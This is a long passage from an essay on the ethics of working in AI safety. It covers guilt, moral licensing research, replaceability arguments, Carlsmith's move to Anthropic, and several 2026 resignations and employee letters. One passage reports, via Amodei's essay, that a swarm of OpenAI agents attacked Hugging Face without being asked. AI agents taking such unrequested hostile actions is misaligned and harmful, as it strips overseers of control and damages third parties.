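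There is even less evidence about AI safety workers. Nobody seems to have published a study that measures guilt among them, follows them for some years and records who gets ill, who leaves and what they achieve. A single survey of people now in the field would mislead because it would miss those who had left. Suppose 100 guilty researchers and 100 others start work, and 40 of the guilty ones and 10 of the others leave exhausted. If the 60 remaining guilty researchers worked longer hours than the 90 others, a survey would make it look as if guilt sustained effort. Even a link between guilt and exhaustion would be hard to interpret, because a tired researcher gets less done and may feel guilty about that.

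### When guilt leads to repair

The experiments suggest that a guilty person is most likely to do some good when she knows whom she has harmed and can still do something for them. In a 2007 experiment described in PsyBlog's *What is Guilt For?*, David Amodio, Eddie Harmon-Jones and Patricia Devine showed white students photographs of faces and told them, falsely, that their brain activity revealed a bad reaction to the Black ones. The students felt guilty, and the brain activity that goes with wanting to approach something fell. It rose again when they could choose magazine articles to read, and the guiltier students were more interested in articles about reducing prejudice. So guilt may hold people back at first and lead them to act only when somebody offers a remedy, though Bright would point out that the remedy here was reading an article.

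The remedy also has to help the person harmed, put the burden on the guilty person, and end at some point. A chemist whose careless work injured a technician can admit it, pay what he owes and change how he works, and he will know when he has done so. An AI researcher who fears that her work may one day harm people she can't name has none of these advantages, so her guilt is likely to keep her awake without repairing anything. She can sometimes replace it with guilt about something specific she did. If she signed off a safety test that she knew was rushed, she can tell her colleagues and the people relying on the result, and run the test again in her own time, not a junior colleague's.

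## Moral licensing and symbolic gestures

Psychologists call it moral licensing when people behave less well after a good deed, or after merely displaying good values, as if they had earned credit. For example, a student who feels guilty about prejudice may read an article on how to reduce it, think he has done his share, and then do less than he would have done without the article. Critics of open letters and public confessions often assume that these gestures work the same way. They say that a woman who signs a statement against her employer's conduct gets the satisfaction of having acted, and so stays in her job.

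### Credits and credentials

Psychologists have proposed two ways in which moral licensing could work. A good deed may earn a person moral credits, which he then uses to offset something he knows is wrong. A man who spent Saturday at a food bank might pad his expenses on Monday and feel that his good deed makes up for it. Or the deed may give him moral credentials, so that he doesn't see a later act as wrong. A manager who hired a woman last month may turn down a strong female candidate today and feel sure that her sex had nothing to do with it.

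Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues (2024), in *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior*, set out what each theory predicts. Credits should work across parts of life, but they shouldn't cover a blatant wrong of the kind the person has just opposed, because that would look hypocritical. Credentials should work only within one part of life, and only if the later act could have an innocent explanation. An AI researcher who has signed a letter about safety would be spending credit if she felt entitled to skip a tedious review. She would be relying on credentials if she assumed that anything she approves must be safe enough because she plainly cares about safety.

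### The cement company

The best-known experiments are in Monin and Miller's *Moral Credentials and the Expression of Prejudice* (2001). In the first, some of 200 Princeton students judged five easily rejected statements, such as "Most women are not really smart". Others judged milder versions about "some women", and a third group saw no statements. All of them then imagined running a cement company and rated whether a sales job among builders and foremen would suit a man or a woman better, on a seven-point scale where 4 meant no difference and higher numbers favoured a man.

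Men who had the chance to reject the blatant statements averaged 5.1, compared with 4.4 for men who saw the milder ones and 4.6 for men who saw none. Women's answers hardly varied, perhaps because the statements insulted them. Reading the statements made no difference to a separate group of 39 men, who rated how ambiguous the statements were but could not disagree with them.

In the second experiment, 132 students first chose one of five applicants for a consulting job. The best-qualified applicant was a white man for some students, and a white woman or a Black man for others. Students who had been able to pick the woman or the Black man leaned further towards a man for the cement job, or towards a white officer for a police force full of racists (4.8 compared with 4.4). The third experiment, with 30 students, used a second experimenter who seemed to know nothing about the first choice. The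 effect was just as large, so Monin and Miller concluded that credentials reassure people about themselves as well as protecting their reputation. The evidence for this is weak because each group had only about ten students.

Choosing the best candidate on the list is almost no evidence of a person's attitude to women, yet it seemed to reassure the students. If so, signing a letter might reassure people too. But Monin and Miller thought credentials make people more comfortable acting on a preference they already have, rather than giving them a new wish to discriminate. On that view, signing would at most help someone who was already looking for permission to stay.

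### How the evidence weakened

In 2015 Irene Blanken and two colleagues combined 91 studies of moral licensing and estimated the effect at 0.31 standard deviations (Cohen's d), slightly larger than the 0.24 by which guilt increased helping.

The studies averaged about 81 participants each, but a study would need about 330 to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size. A small study usually reaches statistical significance only if it happens to find a large effect, so if journals prefer significant results, published studies will overstate the effect. Kuper and Bott (2019), in *Has the evidence for moral licensing been inflated by publication bias?*, used two methods to correct for this in the data from a later meta-analysis. The first measures how much larger the effects are in less precise studies and projects that trend to a study with no sampling error. It gave d =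 −0.05, or no licensing at all. The second estimates how much more likely significant results are to be included in the data, and gave d = 0.18. Kuper and Bott thought the first figure might be too low and the second too high. They also found that the later meta-analysis had entered one effect of about 0.5 as 3.2, because the original paper had mislabelled its figures.

Large replications pointed the same way. A multi-laboratory project repeated the cement company experiment with 3,134 people and found d = 0.15, compared with 0.87 in the original. *Licensing via Credentials* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) repeated the second experiment online with 932 Americans, after reviewers had approved the plan. For race the effect was close to zero (0.02 to 0.08). For sex it was reversed (−0.50 to −0.38), so people who had been able to choose a woman were less inclined to favour a man afterwards. Americans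 may answer such questions differently now, so this doesn't prove that the original result was a fluke, but it does show that the effect is unreliable.

Donnelly, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Moral Licensing*, chose experiments at random from the literature, which avoids the objection that researchers happened to pick weak studies. They repeated each one online with two and a half times as many participants. Licensing appeared in 73 per cent of the original findings but in 8 per cent of the replications. Another 20 per cent of the replications showed the opposite, good behaviour followed by more good behaviour, and 72 per cent showed neither. One of the experiments asked Christians to pray before deciding on a donation, to see whether prayer would take the place of money, and its replication did not show licensing.

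### Being watched

Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Observation Moderates the Moral Licensing Effect*, suggested that licensing depends on reputation, an explanation that would preserve part of the theory. Someone who has shown other people that she is good can relax a little without losing their good opinion, but she gains nothing by relaxing if nobody saw the good deed. This could be why licensing has disappeared from so many of the experiments that researchers have moved online, where participants are alone.

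Rotella and colleagues analyzed 115 experiments with 21,770 participants to test whether moral licensing depends on being observed. The effect was 0.65, on a scale nearly identical to Cohen's d, when people knew others would see their answers, and 0.13 when nobody was watching. After correction for publication bias, it fell to 0.51 for observed participants and about zero for unobserved ones.

This is the best argument for thinking that licensing is real, but the result for observed people comes from only 11 effects and 546 participants, and the corrected estimate could plausibly lie anywhere from 0 to 0.79. The comparison is also between experiments that differed in other ways. A proper test would randomly assign a large number of people to be watched or left alone. The result also conflicts with Monin and Miller's third experiment, in which credentials had an effect even though the audience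 didn't know about them, but that experiment was too small to be strong evidence.

If moral licensing depends on reputation, people who protest publicly are more likely to allow themselves a later lapse than people who protest privately. An open letter, such as the one employees of AI companies signed in July 2026, is a very public gesture.

### Poppies and petitions

In 2014, Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza studied token support, meaning acts such as wearing a badge or joining a Facebook group that require almost nothing of the supporter. In one test, they gave some people a free poppy to wear and others a poppy hidden in an envelope, then invited them to donate. Civil Society's *Slacktivism report claims that social media campaigns may be in vain* gives average donations of 34 cents from people with a poppy on display, 86 cents from people with one in an envelope, and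 15 cents from people who had not been offered a poppy.

The study is usually quoted as showing that public gestures reduce giving, but they reduced it only in comparison with private gestures. People who wore the poppy gave more than people who got none, so a charity that handed out poppies in the street would have raised more money. Some of the wearers may have given because they had just received a present. Critics who say that a public statement replaces action are comparing it with no statement, and these figures are evidence against that claim.

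Experiments on petitions and similar gestures have had mixed results. Yu-Hao Lee and Gary Hsieh found in 2013 that people who signed an online petition were more likely to donate to a related charity, while people who refused to sign gave more to an unrelated one, as if to make up for it. In another study, people who could click a box saying they supported UNICEF later wrote fewer slogans for it, but were just as likely to buy its chocolate. Some animal advocates worry that signing a petition for less meat makes people less willing to give it up themselves. Researchers who tested this in two experiments found no sign of it.

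Verena Tiefenbeck and colleagues found some evidence of licensing at home in 2013. Residents of an apartment complex who received weekly feedback on their water use cut it by 6 per cent, but their electricity use rose by 5.6 per cent compared with their neighbours'. People who buy carbon offsets might similarly feel free to fly more. In the nearest evidence, GESIS's *New publication* reports that people who had not flown for some years felt less guilty about eating meat when a survey first reminded them of not flying, though this doesn't show that they ate more of it. *No Evidence of Within-Domain Moral Licensing in the Environmental Domain* (Urban, Braun Kohlová and Bahník, 2021), a preregistered study with 1,765 participants, found that recalling their own green behaviour did not make people less supportive of green policies.

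### Small commitments that lead to larger ones

Long before anyone wrote about licensing, psychologists had found the opposite effect, in which agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. Salesmen call this getting a foot in the door. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser reported that they had asked Californian householders to display a three-inch sign about safe driving. Two weeks later somebody else asked them to put a large, ugly one on the front lawn. About three quarters agreed, compared with 17 per cent of householders who had received no earlier request.

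Ferguson and colleagues combined both kinds of research, with 217 effects and 31,242 participants. In foot-in-the-door studies that asked for help with something worthwhile, a small favour made people more willing to do a larger one, by 0.44 standard deviations. In the other studies, a good deed was followed by slightly more bad behaviour, such as cheating (0.25), though this shrank to about zero after correction for missing studies. A good deed had practically no effect on later good behaviour (0.03). The claim that signatures replace more demanding action, such as resigning, speaking out or giving money, is about later good behaviour, so on average the experiments don't support it.

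An average effect of zero can hide some people doing less and others doing more. In their review *Consistency Versus Licensing Effects of Past Moral Behavior* (2016), Mullen and Monin conclude that people tend to stay consistent when they connect what they did with their values, and to feel licensed to act less morally when they think concretely about what they have accomplished. A petition signer who thinks "I care about this" is therefore more likely to take further action than one who thinks "I've dealt with that". Foot-in-the-door studies also include a second request, whereas many petitions end with a thank-you page, and signers who aren't asked for more may do nothing further.

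A gesture may still help a cause even if people then feel licensed to do less. In laboratory experiments on charity described in UniDistance's *Net effects of moral licensing*, people who had already donated tended to give less the next time, but repeated chances to give could raise the total. Someone who gives £10 in March, and therefore £6 instead of £10 in June, has given £6 more than if they had been asked only in June.

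### Has the gesture replaced anything?

Someone who accuses a signer of substituting a gesture for action is claiming that she would have acted if she hadn't signed. Suppose 500 employees sign a letter of protest and 10 of them later resign. If only 8 would have resigned without the letter, it didn't replace any resignations. If 30 would have, it replaced 20, and the accusation is right unless the letter achieved more than those 20 resignations would have. We can't tell which is true just from the fact that 490 signers stayed. Most people who sign letters were never going to resign, and a gesture that replaces nothing may still have the symbolic value that Adams described.

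The experiments can't settle the question for a particular person, either. In *Moral Accounting and Real Effort*, Feess, Sarel and Schilling (2026) call the evidence mixed and note that studies differ in whether participants choose their first act or are assigned it. A signer has chosen hers, and she may have argued about it with colleagues for weeks, unlike a participant who ticks a box in an experiment.

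The strongest evidence that a gesture has replaced further action is a plan dropped soon after it. If an employee had drafted a resignation or arranged to meet a regulator, and let the plan drop in the week after signing a protest letter, the signature probably took its place. It is also a bad sign if, when asked to refuse a particular task, she replies that she signed the letter, because she is treating the signature as proof that she has done enough. If she says that she can't afford to lose her job, she may be timid or she may be right, but she isn't using the letter as an excuse.

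People can also treat feeling guilty as a substitute for making amends. When a colleague asks a man to correct a misleading report and he replies that he already feels terrible about it, he is offering the feeling in place of the correction. But guilt doesn't usually replace action. Most licensing experiments begin with a good deed rather than guilt, and people who have just done something wrong tend to behave better afterwards, by an average of 0.27 standard deviations in Ferguson and colleagues' second analysis.

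Publicity is weaker evidence. Someone who would sign only if her name appeared may be after a reputation, but she may also want it printed because a protest letter needs names to have any effect. It is more useful to ask her, before she signs, what she plans to do if the company ignores the letter, and to ask again if it does.

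## Joining a frontier AI developer

Some people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe are offered jobs at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Critics may accuse those who refuse of caring more about clean hands than about making the technology safer, and those who accept of rationalizing a well-paid job and presenting it as a burden. The choice differs from George's mainly in that the work on offer is often meant to make the technology less dangerous.

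### Joe Carlsmith's reasons

At the end of October 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving, where he had spent nearly seven years studying the risks of advanced AI. He was going to Anthropic to help write the specification for how its AI model, Claude, should behave. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained the move and set out much of the case against it.

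He puts the probability that this technology will destroy humanity's future in double digits, and he thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of playing an important part in that. He thinks nobody has an adequate plan for safely building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He had spent much of the previous year writing up the best plan he could find, which he says amounts to getting lucky or getting AIs to solve the problem for us. He doesn't think the medical and economic benefits justify the danger. In his view, a "wiser, more prudent, and more coordinated world" would not let any company, including Anthropic, try to build superintelligence with what we know now.

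Carlsmith thinks the only viable justification for trying to build advanced AI is that somebody else will build it otherwise. He supports global restraint, which would remove that justification. Without such restraint, he doesn't think Anthropic should just shut down, because some of its competitors would continue anyway. He also thinks a leading company is better placed than outsiders to do some useful things, such as studying the newest models, publishing what it finds and giving credible warnings. He feels worse about the industry when he imagines it without Anthropic, though he adds that a fair comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead. He concludes that the company probably does more good than harm, but he is less sure of this than he would like to be.

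His decision doesn't depend on that conclusion, because he thinks a person can do good inside an institution that does harm overall. He accepts that an employee should expect, by default, to strengthen whatever the institution is doing, so she needs a particular reason to think her own work will have the opposite effect. His reason is that he would be improving the specification, which he expects to affect how people can misuse AI. He also thinks a model could cause a disaster while obeying badly written instructions. He gives some weight to the objection that most of the danger comes from AIs that ignore their specification, in which case improving it would help less.

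Anthropic must approve what Carlsmith writes about his work there, but he negotiated the right to write freely about everything else. He says that if the job stops him writing as much as he wants, he will have a strong reason to leave. He planned to manage his finances so that he could leave comfortably. A reader asked why he would accept shares in a company whose dangers he might have to judge. He answered that he would take them for now, partly to give money away and partly for his own and his family's security, and that he might give them up later.

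In a footnote, Carlsmith makes a mild version of the clean-hands charge. He thinks parts of the AI safety community have been "overly purist/deontological/fastidious" about the chance that safety research will also make AI more powerful, though he sees arguments on both sides. That criticism fits a researcher who drops a useful project because it might have some commercial application, but not someone who turns down a job at Anthropic because she thinks Carlsmith is wrong about the company's effect on the world.

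### Was he rationalising?

Under a copy of Carlsmith's essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, one commenter said that it read as a full justification for not working at Anthropic, and that Carlsmith was struggling to justify a job he knew, deep down, to be unconscionable. Another reader replied that Carlsmith probably just disagreed about which arguments were stronger. The campaigner Holly Elmore called him a "Sellout" on Twitter and called the essay "grade A cope". The interviewer in *The moral critic of the AI industry* had felt some understanding for Carlsmith because his reasoning seemed anguished, but wondered after reading Elmore whether this had been too forgiving.

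The interviewer was right to be wary of treating anguish as evidence, since a writer decides how much of it to show. But the objections Carlsmith concedes are not good evidence that he is rationalising either, because people who deceive themselves usually avoid the best arguments against them. His views are also consistent. Someone can think a race should never have started and still think that, while it is going on, it is better to have a careful competitor in it.

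The essay is weaker on when to stop. Carlsmith says Anthropic may one day have to drop out of the race, but he doesn't say what would show that the day had come, a question at least one reader has asked him. He says he is wary of any hope that depends on the company doing something commercially crippling. If he has no condition in mind, he could fall into the effectiveness trap and keep putting off objections to save his influence for later ones.

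The argument that someone else will build it also depends on how bad the other developer is, and people inside a company may not judge its rivals fairly. Carlsmith admits that the argument has bad versions, such as when the person making it mostly wants to be part of the action. Coxon, who gave up his equity to leave Anthropic, told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast competitors. But he thought "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped justify pushing ahead.

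### Always refusing

Some critics tell every engineer who asks them about jobs at frontier AI developers to say no. They argue that these companies exist to make AI more capable, and that the pressure to do so shapes their safety work. For example, researchers interested in safety helped to develop the technique of training a model on people's ratings of its answers, which also made chatbots good enough to sell. The critics also doubt the value of joining in order to blow the whistle later. A company can keep its most sensitive work for senior staff, and because an insider can usually blow the whistle only once, she may wait too long for the perfect moment. They add that anyone good enough to get hired could do good research somewhere else.

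Elmore runs PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development. In *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted*, Elmore (2025) told people who had joined AI companies to influence them that they were deluded. One idealist in a company of a thousand, with investors to satisfy, will not change it, she wrote, and "the influence goes entirely the other way". She thinks such people, like the frog in slowly heating water, don't notice the change. In 2016 she favoured getting safety-minded people into OpenAI, but she changed her mind after ChatGPT showed how valuable the product was and a race began. She also said that if all the safety-minded staff left together, almost nothing would change at the companies, but the movement outside would become clearer and more willing to speak out.

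People probably do change in these jobs. *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, written by someone about to join a safety team, predicts that a newcomer's views will drift, perhaps "slowly and sneakily", towards those of the people she talks to every day. It adds that her colleagues may be right, in which case the drift would be an improvement. Elmore's version is hard to test, because she also says that nobody would choose this path to influence unless they were already "frogboiled". On that view, any insider who disagrees with her does so because they are frogboiled. Some safety staff resigned from OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence in its leaders, so the change is not inevitable.

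Like any insider, an applicant should set a limit in advance. She can write down how dangerous she thinks the work is, so that a friend outside the company can compare it with what she says a year later. Commenters on Elmore's post also suggested precautions such as living well below the salary and keeping a social life that doesn't depend on the company. Carlsmith had published his views for years, so anyone can check whether they change. He declined to promise that they wouldn't, which was reasonable because he might learn something that gave him reason to revise them.

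### Stigma

The psychologist Geoffrey Miller wants people to treat jobs at frontier AI developers as shameful. In *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI* (2023), he predicted public revulsion against AI and planned to argue that this might reduce the risk of extinction faster than regulation. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can.) He went further in 2025 with *A plea for having the courage to morally stigmatize the people*. Miller thinks that someone who says these companies are endangering everybody's children, but won't condemn the people who work there, will not be believed. He would denounce all the employees as "traitors to our species", including the safety staff, whose work he considers to be for show. After some months of shame and ostracism, he would offer them redemption if they blew the whistle on their employers.

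One person replied to Miller with a story from the Talmud. Rabbi Meir prayed for the deaths of some hooligans who were tormenting him, and his wife Berurya pointed out that the psalm asks for sins to cease, not sinners. This person was willing to call the work evil, but thought that calling the workers evil would make it harder for them to change their minds gradually. Miller answered that a decade of friendly persuasion had failed.

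Miller moves from arguing about what people's work may cause to arguing about what kind of people they are, as Orwell did with the pacifists and later regretted. In the same discussion, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, whose job is to get AI systems to do what people intend, said that stigma would not work. The researcher had taken the job because of the risk, and found talking to the critics less appealing when they made comparisons with the Nazis. One reply from a target of the stigma is weak evidence of how it affects people who are still choosing a career.

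Stigma probably deters people most when it comes from people they respect. If only people worried about AI despise these jobs, the applicants who stay away will mostly be worried about AI too, and companies will fill the posts with people who aren't worried. If the general public came to despise the work, as many people now despise selling tobacco, the companies might struggle to hire anybody. Miller hoped for the second result, but a campaign confined to a few internet forums might produce the first.

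### Advice for each kind of job

80,000 Hours, a charity that advises people who want careers that do a lot of good, answers "it's complicated" in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023, last substantially revised in August 2024). It recommends considering jobs in safety research, in setting the rules for releasing models, and in security against theft. It advises people to avoid most other jobs, from building more powerful models to marketing and fundraising, unless they trust a company's leaders enough to feel "awesome" about helping it succeed. The two groups are hard to separate, because safety research that makes a model do what customers want also helps the company sell it. 80,000 Hours guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk overall, but admits that people argue about which research does.

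It also warns applicants to notice if the job changes, citing reports of companies suggesting that people who applied for safety work try out for something else. It advises employees to stay in touch with people outside the company who worry about the same risks, and to avoid situations where quitting would be very hard.

In July 2026, 80,000 Hours' *Why we're increasing the AI focus of our job board* described an "all-hands-on-deck situation" and announced that the board would stop advertising senior and mid-career jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change. The board now lists 39 openings at Anthropic, 28 at OpenAI and 28 at Google DeepMind, all in safety, policy or security. It also lists more than a hundred jobs at research groups, charities and governments, so people who refuse to work at the companies have other options. 80,000 Hours discloses that a co-founder of Coefficient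 Giving, its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president. This connection is relevant to its advice, although the advice does not read like recruitment material.

### The replaceability sum

In an online argument about whether alignment researchers should accept money from the US Department of War, one participant accused an objector of optimising for the feeling of clean hands. He argued that the department would build its systems anyway, and that they would be less safe if careful researchers refused to help.

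The argument depends on who would do the work instead. Let *a* be the good someone would do in the job and *c* the harm, measured on the same scale. Let *r* be the chance that the company would fill the post with someone else if she refused, and let *a′* and *c′* be the good and harm that this replacement would do. Then the gain from joining is

(*a* − *c*) − *r*(*a′* − *c′*)

Suppose a careful researcher would do 5 units of good by catching dangerous flaws before release, and 3 units of harm by helping the company move faster. Suppose also that if she declined the job, the probability *r* that the company would hire someone else is 0.9. The net effect of her joining depends heavily on who would replace her and on whether the job changes her.

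| Researcher (good, harm) | Replacement (good, harm) | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|
| Careful (5, 3) | Zealous (1, 4) | 2 − 0.9 × (−3) = 4.7 |
| Careful (5, 3) | Also careful (4, 3) | 2 − 0.9 × 1 = 1.1 |
| Changed by the job (3, 3.5) | Also careful (4, 3) | −0.5 − 0.9 × 1 = −1.4 |
| Changed by the job (3, 3.5) | Zealous (1, 4) | −0.5 − 0.9 × (−3) = 2.2 |

In the first case, which is the one the man in the online argument had in mind, 2.7 of the 4.7 units come from keeping the zealous person out. But many people who apply for safety jobs are worried about AI themselves, and according to *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, far more people want such jobs than the companies can hire. The runner-up for a safety post is therefore quite likely to be careful too, and the gain is closer to 1.1.

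If the job would change her, the case for taking it depends on how likely the replacement is to be zealous. If that probability is *q*, her gain is −1.4 + 3.6*q*, which is positive only when *q* is above about 0.39.

The result is different for an engineer whose whole job is to make models more powerful. 80,000 Hours points out that a company's offer suggests she would do the work better than the next candidate, which means she would do more harm if the work is harmful. Suppose she would do 1 unit of good and 4 of harm, while a slightly weaker engineer would do 0.8 and 3.2. With *r* still at 0.9, the net effect of her joining is −3 + 2.16, or −0.84. Joining still makes things worse, even though somebody else would have done most of the damage.

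### What she can estimate

Some of these numbers are easier to guess than others. An applicant for a safety job can get some idea of *a* by asking former members of the team what their work changed in the last model the company released, and some idea of *r* by asking how many other candidates reached the final round. The number of finalists is an uncertain guide, because a company short of good people might hire both her and the runner-up. In that case refusing would leave a gap, *r* would be close to zero, and the character of the replacement would hardly matter. 80,000 Hours takes the high salaries and fast hiring as signs of such a shortage, and thinks replaceability is usually too hard to model to count for much.

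Nobody can estimate *c* with much confidence, because people who have worked on AI safety for years disagree about whether some of its best-known research did more harm than good. The replacement's figures are even harder to estimate. George's older colleague knew the rival chemist, but an applicant to Anthropic usually has to imagine her rival, and if she wants the job she has a motive to imagine someone awful. She is also poorly placed to predict how much the job would change her.

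The calculation is therefore more useful for finding out what a decision depends on than for making it. If joining looks good only when the replacement is a zealot, she should look for evidence that he would be one.

### What the sum leaves out

The formula compares joining only with leaving the post to someone else, as if a person who refused would do nothing. If she could do 3 units of good at a research charity, and the charity would not otherwise fill her place, joining for a gain of 1.1 would be a mistake. Carlsmith says that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and that this is the most likely reason he would leave. The commenter who accused him of tying himself in knots thought he should be campaigning for an international treaty. The replacement, too, may be leaving useful work that nobody else will do if he takes the post.

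The formula also leaves out how her decision affects other people's opinions. Carlsmith worried that the public would take his move as an endorsement of Anthropic's conduct, and that too many safety researchers were already gathering at one company. Elmore thinks the greatest harm is that people who work at these companies, or hope to, stop speaking plainly about the danger. Others reply that people listen more to a former insider. Both effects are real, but nobody seems to have measured either.

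Each applicant also treats everyone else's choice as fixed. Suppose three hundred careful researchers all accept because each expects a zealot to take her place. Each may be right about her own case. But if all three hundred had refused and said why, the companies might not have found three hundred competent zealots, and governments might have asked questions. Carlsmith mentions that people who reason alike should perhaps choose as a group, but he thinks this gives Anthropic little reason to stop, since its most reckless competitors don't reason as it does. That answer is less persuasive for the researchers, many of whom read the same forums and reason similarly.

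Finally, subtracting *c* from *a* assumes that a benefit can make up for a risk to people's lives. A positive total will not persuade someone who accepts a constraint against helping to impose a double-digit chance of death on people without their consent. Carlsmith treats this as a separate question and doesn't try to settle it in detail, though he has a fairly strong intuition that some of his friends are right to work at these companies. 80,000 Hours says there is a strong common-sense case against doing harmful work yourself, even if someone else would do it otherwise. On Gardner's view of accomplices, someone who joined for the salary can't cite the zealot in their defence afterwards.

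Someone who refuses because of a constraint can still be accused of letting other people suffer for her principle. But a woman who refuses because she expects the job to change her, as in the third row of the table, is not putting her purity ahead of other people's welfare. She thinks that after two years there she would do less good than the person the company would have hired instead.

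## Staying at a frontier AI developer or resigning

An employee of a frontier AI developer can see much that an applicant has to guess, but she also has a salary, colleagues and perhaps shares to lose. In 2026 several employees resigned and published their reasons, while others publicly expressed the same fears and kept their jobs.

### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on pretraining for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In pretraining, a model learns from an enormous body of text before developers train it to behave in particular ways. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence.

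In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) reports that Coxon accused OpenAI's staff of failing to grasp what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff did understand the stakes but were locked in a race because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly. Carlsmith had accepted roughly the same argument when he joined Anthropic, and Coxon gave it as a reason to leave. Coxon also said that senior people who sound calm in the press admit in private to being afraid. He called on other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms 'gambling with our lives'* (2026).

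According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure on it. He did not allege that it was fake. He had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but he told Axios that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. So he was accusing the companies of gambling by building this technology in these conditions at all, and readers who took this as a report of broken rules misread him.

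He also knew Anthropic less well than OpenAI. Axios says he had been at Anthropic for four months. The blog post *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) cites a report that he arrived only in July.

Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views by the next day and 169 million by 13 September. Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 drew 6.1 million, though he made a similar complaint that safety had come second to products. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, thinks the timing helped, since Americans had by then turned against data centres. He also describes how a belief can spread through repetition, whether or not it is true, so the size of Coxon's audience is no evidence that Coxon was right.

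### Colleagues who agreed and stayed

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one.

Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, recommended Coxon's posts and added his own account in a personal capacity. He wrote that more senior employees tend to be more worried. He said developers carry on partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think they are racing against less responsible rivals. In his account, they can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but cannot reliably align them, and their plan, in so far as they have one, is to build systems good enough at alignment to align their successors.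 He said he worked on safety at Anthropic because he hoped to make extinction less likely.

Four days after Coxon resigned, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a long essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he argued that companies must slow the rate at which they make models more capable. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, without being asked to. He did not give Coxon's resignation as a reason. Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two of study now could greatly reduce the risk. He committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's,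 but he said that pacing did not mean halting training.

The next day, according to paddo, he told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". They still disagreed substantially, because Coxon had said the remedy might include a temporary ban on making models more capable. Hubinger, Marks and Amodei all accepted that the danger was serious but reached a different conclusion from Coxon about where to work.

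### The July letter

Marks had already signed a letter that employees of several AI companies published in July. One report in September put the number of signers at more than 1,100, and another put it at more than 1,300. The letter's website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), eventually listed 1,386.

The signers warned that AI research might soon be automated and that the technology might then develop faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace. This would provide the means to slow down, but the signers did not call for a slowdown on any particular date, and the statement contains no promise about what they would do if the government ignored them.

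Signing probably took little courage, at least at Anthropic, since Amodei himself signed. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division also signed. A junior employee's signature is therefore weak evidence of how much she would give up for the cause. But unlike one person's brave refusal, a public list of people at rival companies who want the option to slow down makes an agreement between the companies easier to imagine. This matters because each company says it cannot slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI made this point in a comment on the site, saying that no one was willing to stop unilaterally and that survival depended on coordination.

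### Two departures in February

Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards team at Anthropic, resigned in February. In his letter, quoted by Gizmodo, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from a series of interconnected crises as well as from AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. The letter had footnotes and ended with a poem by William Stafford, and people made fun of it. *The Poet Who Saw Mythos First* quotes someone saying they had never before seen a resignation letter with "main character energy".

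The people who mocked Sharma were accusing him of moral self-indulgence because of how he wrote, but someone can write floridly about something that troubles him deeply. The better criticism is that Sharma named no decision that Anthropic had got wrong, so a reader who believed all of it would not have known what to ask the company to change.

In the same month the economist Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in the *New York Times*. People had told the chatbot about their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs, and she feared that a business that depended on advertising would come to use this information against them. She suggested other ways to fund the service. Her concern was much narrower than human extinction, but readers could check whether the advertisements existed, and a regulator could act on them.

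### What it cost to leave and what it paid to stay

Anthropic's employees have to stay for six months before any of their shares vest. Coxon left two months short of that and gave up all of his. If he had stayed, he would have had shares by early November. The company made its stock market debut on 19 November, after an offering that raised $81 billion, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

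He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, critics suspect that AI companies advertise the danger of their products to look powerful and to invite regulation that favours them. His statement only partly answers that suspicion, because Coxon kept his shares in OpenAI and could still profit if frightening the public raises the value of AI companies. But the shares are a poor reason to doubt him, since he had accused OpenAI of recklessness too, and a ban on improving models would presumably make its shares worth less.

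Giving up the money, like the resignation of the engineer worried about storage tanks, is better evidence than words that he meant what he said, but it did no other good. If he had stayed until November, he could have given the shares to people working on safety. He would also have spent two more months on work that he thought was endangering everyone, and anyone who believed that and stayed for the money, even to give it away, would have needed to justify staying.

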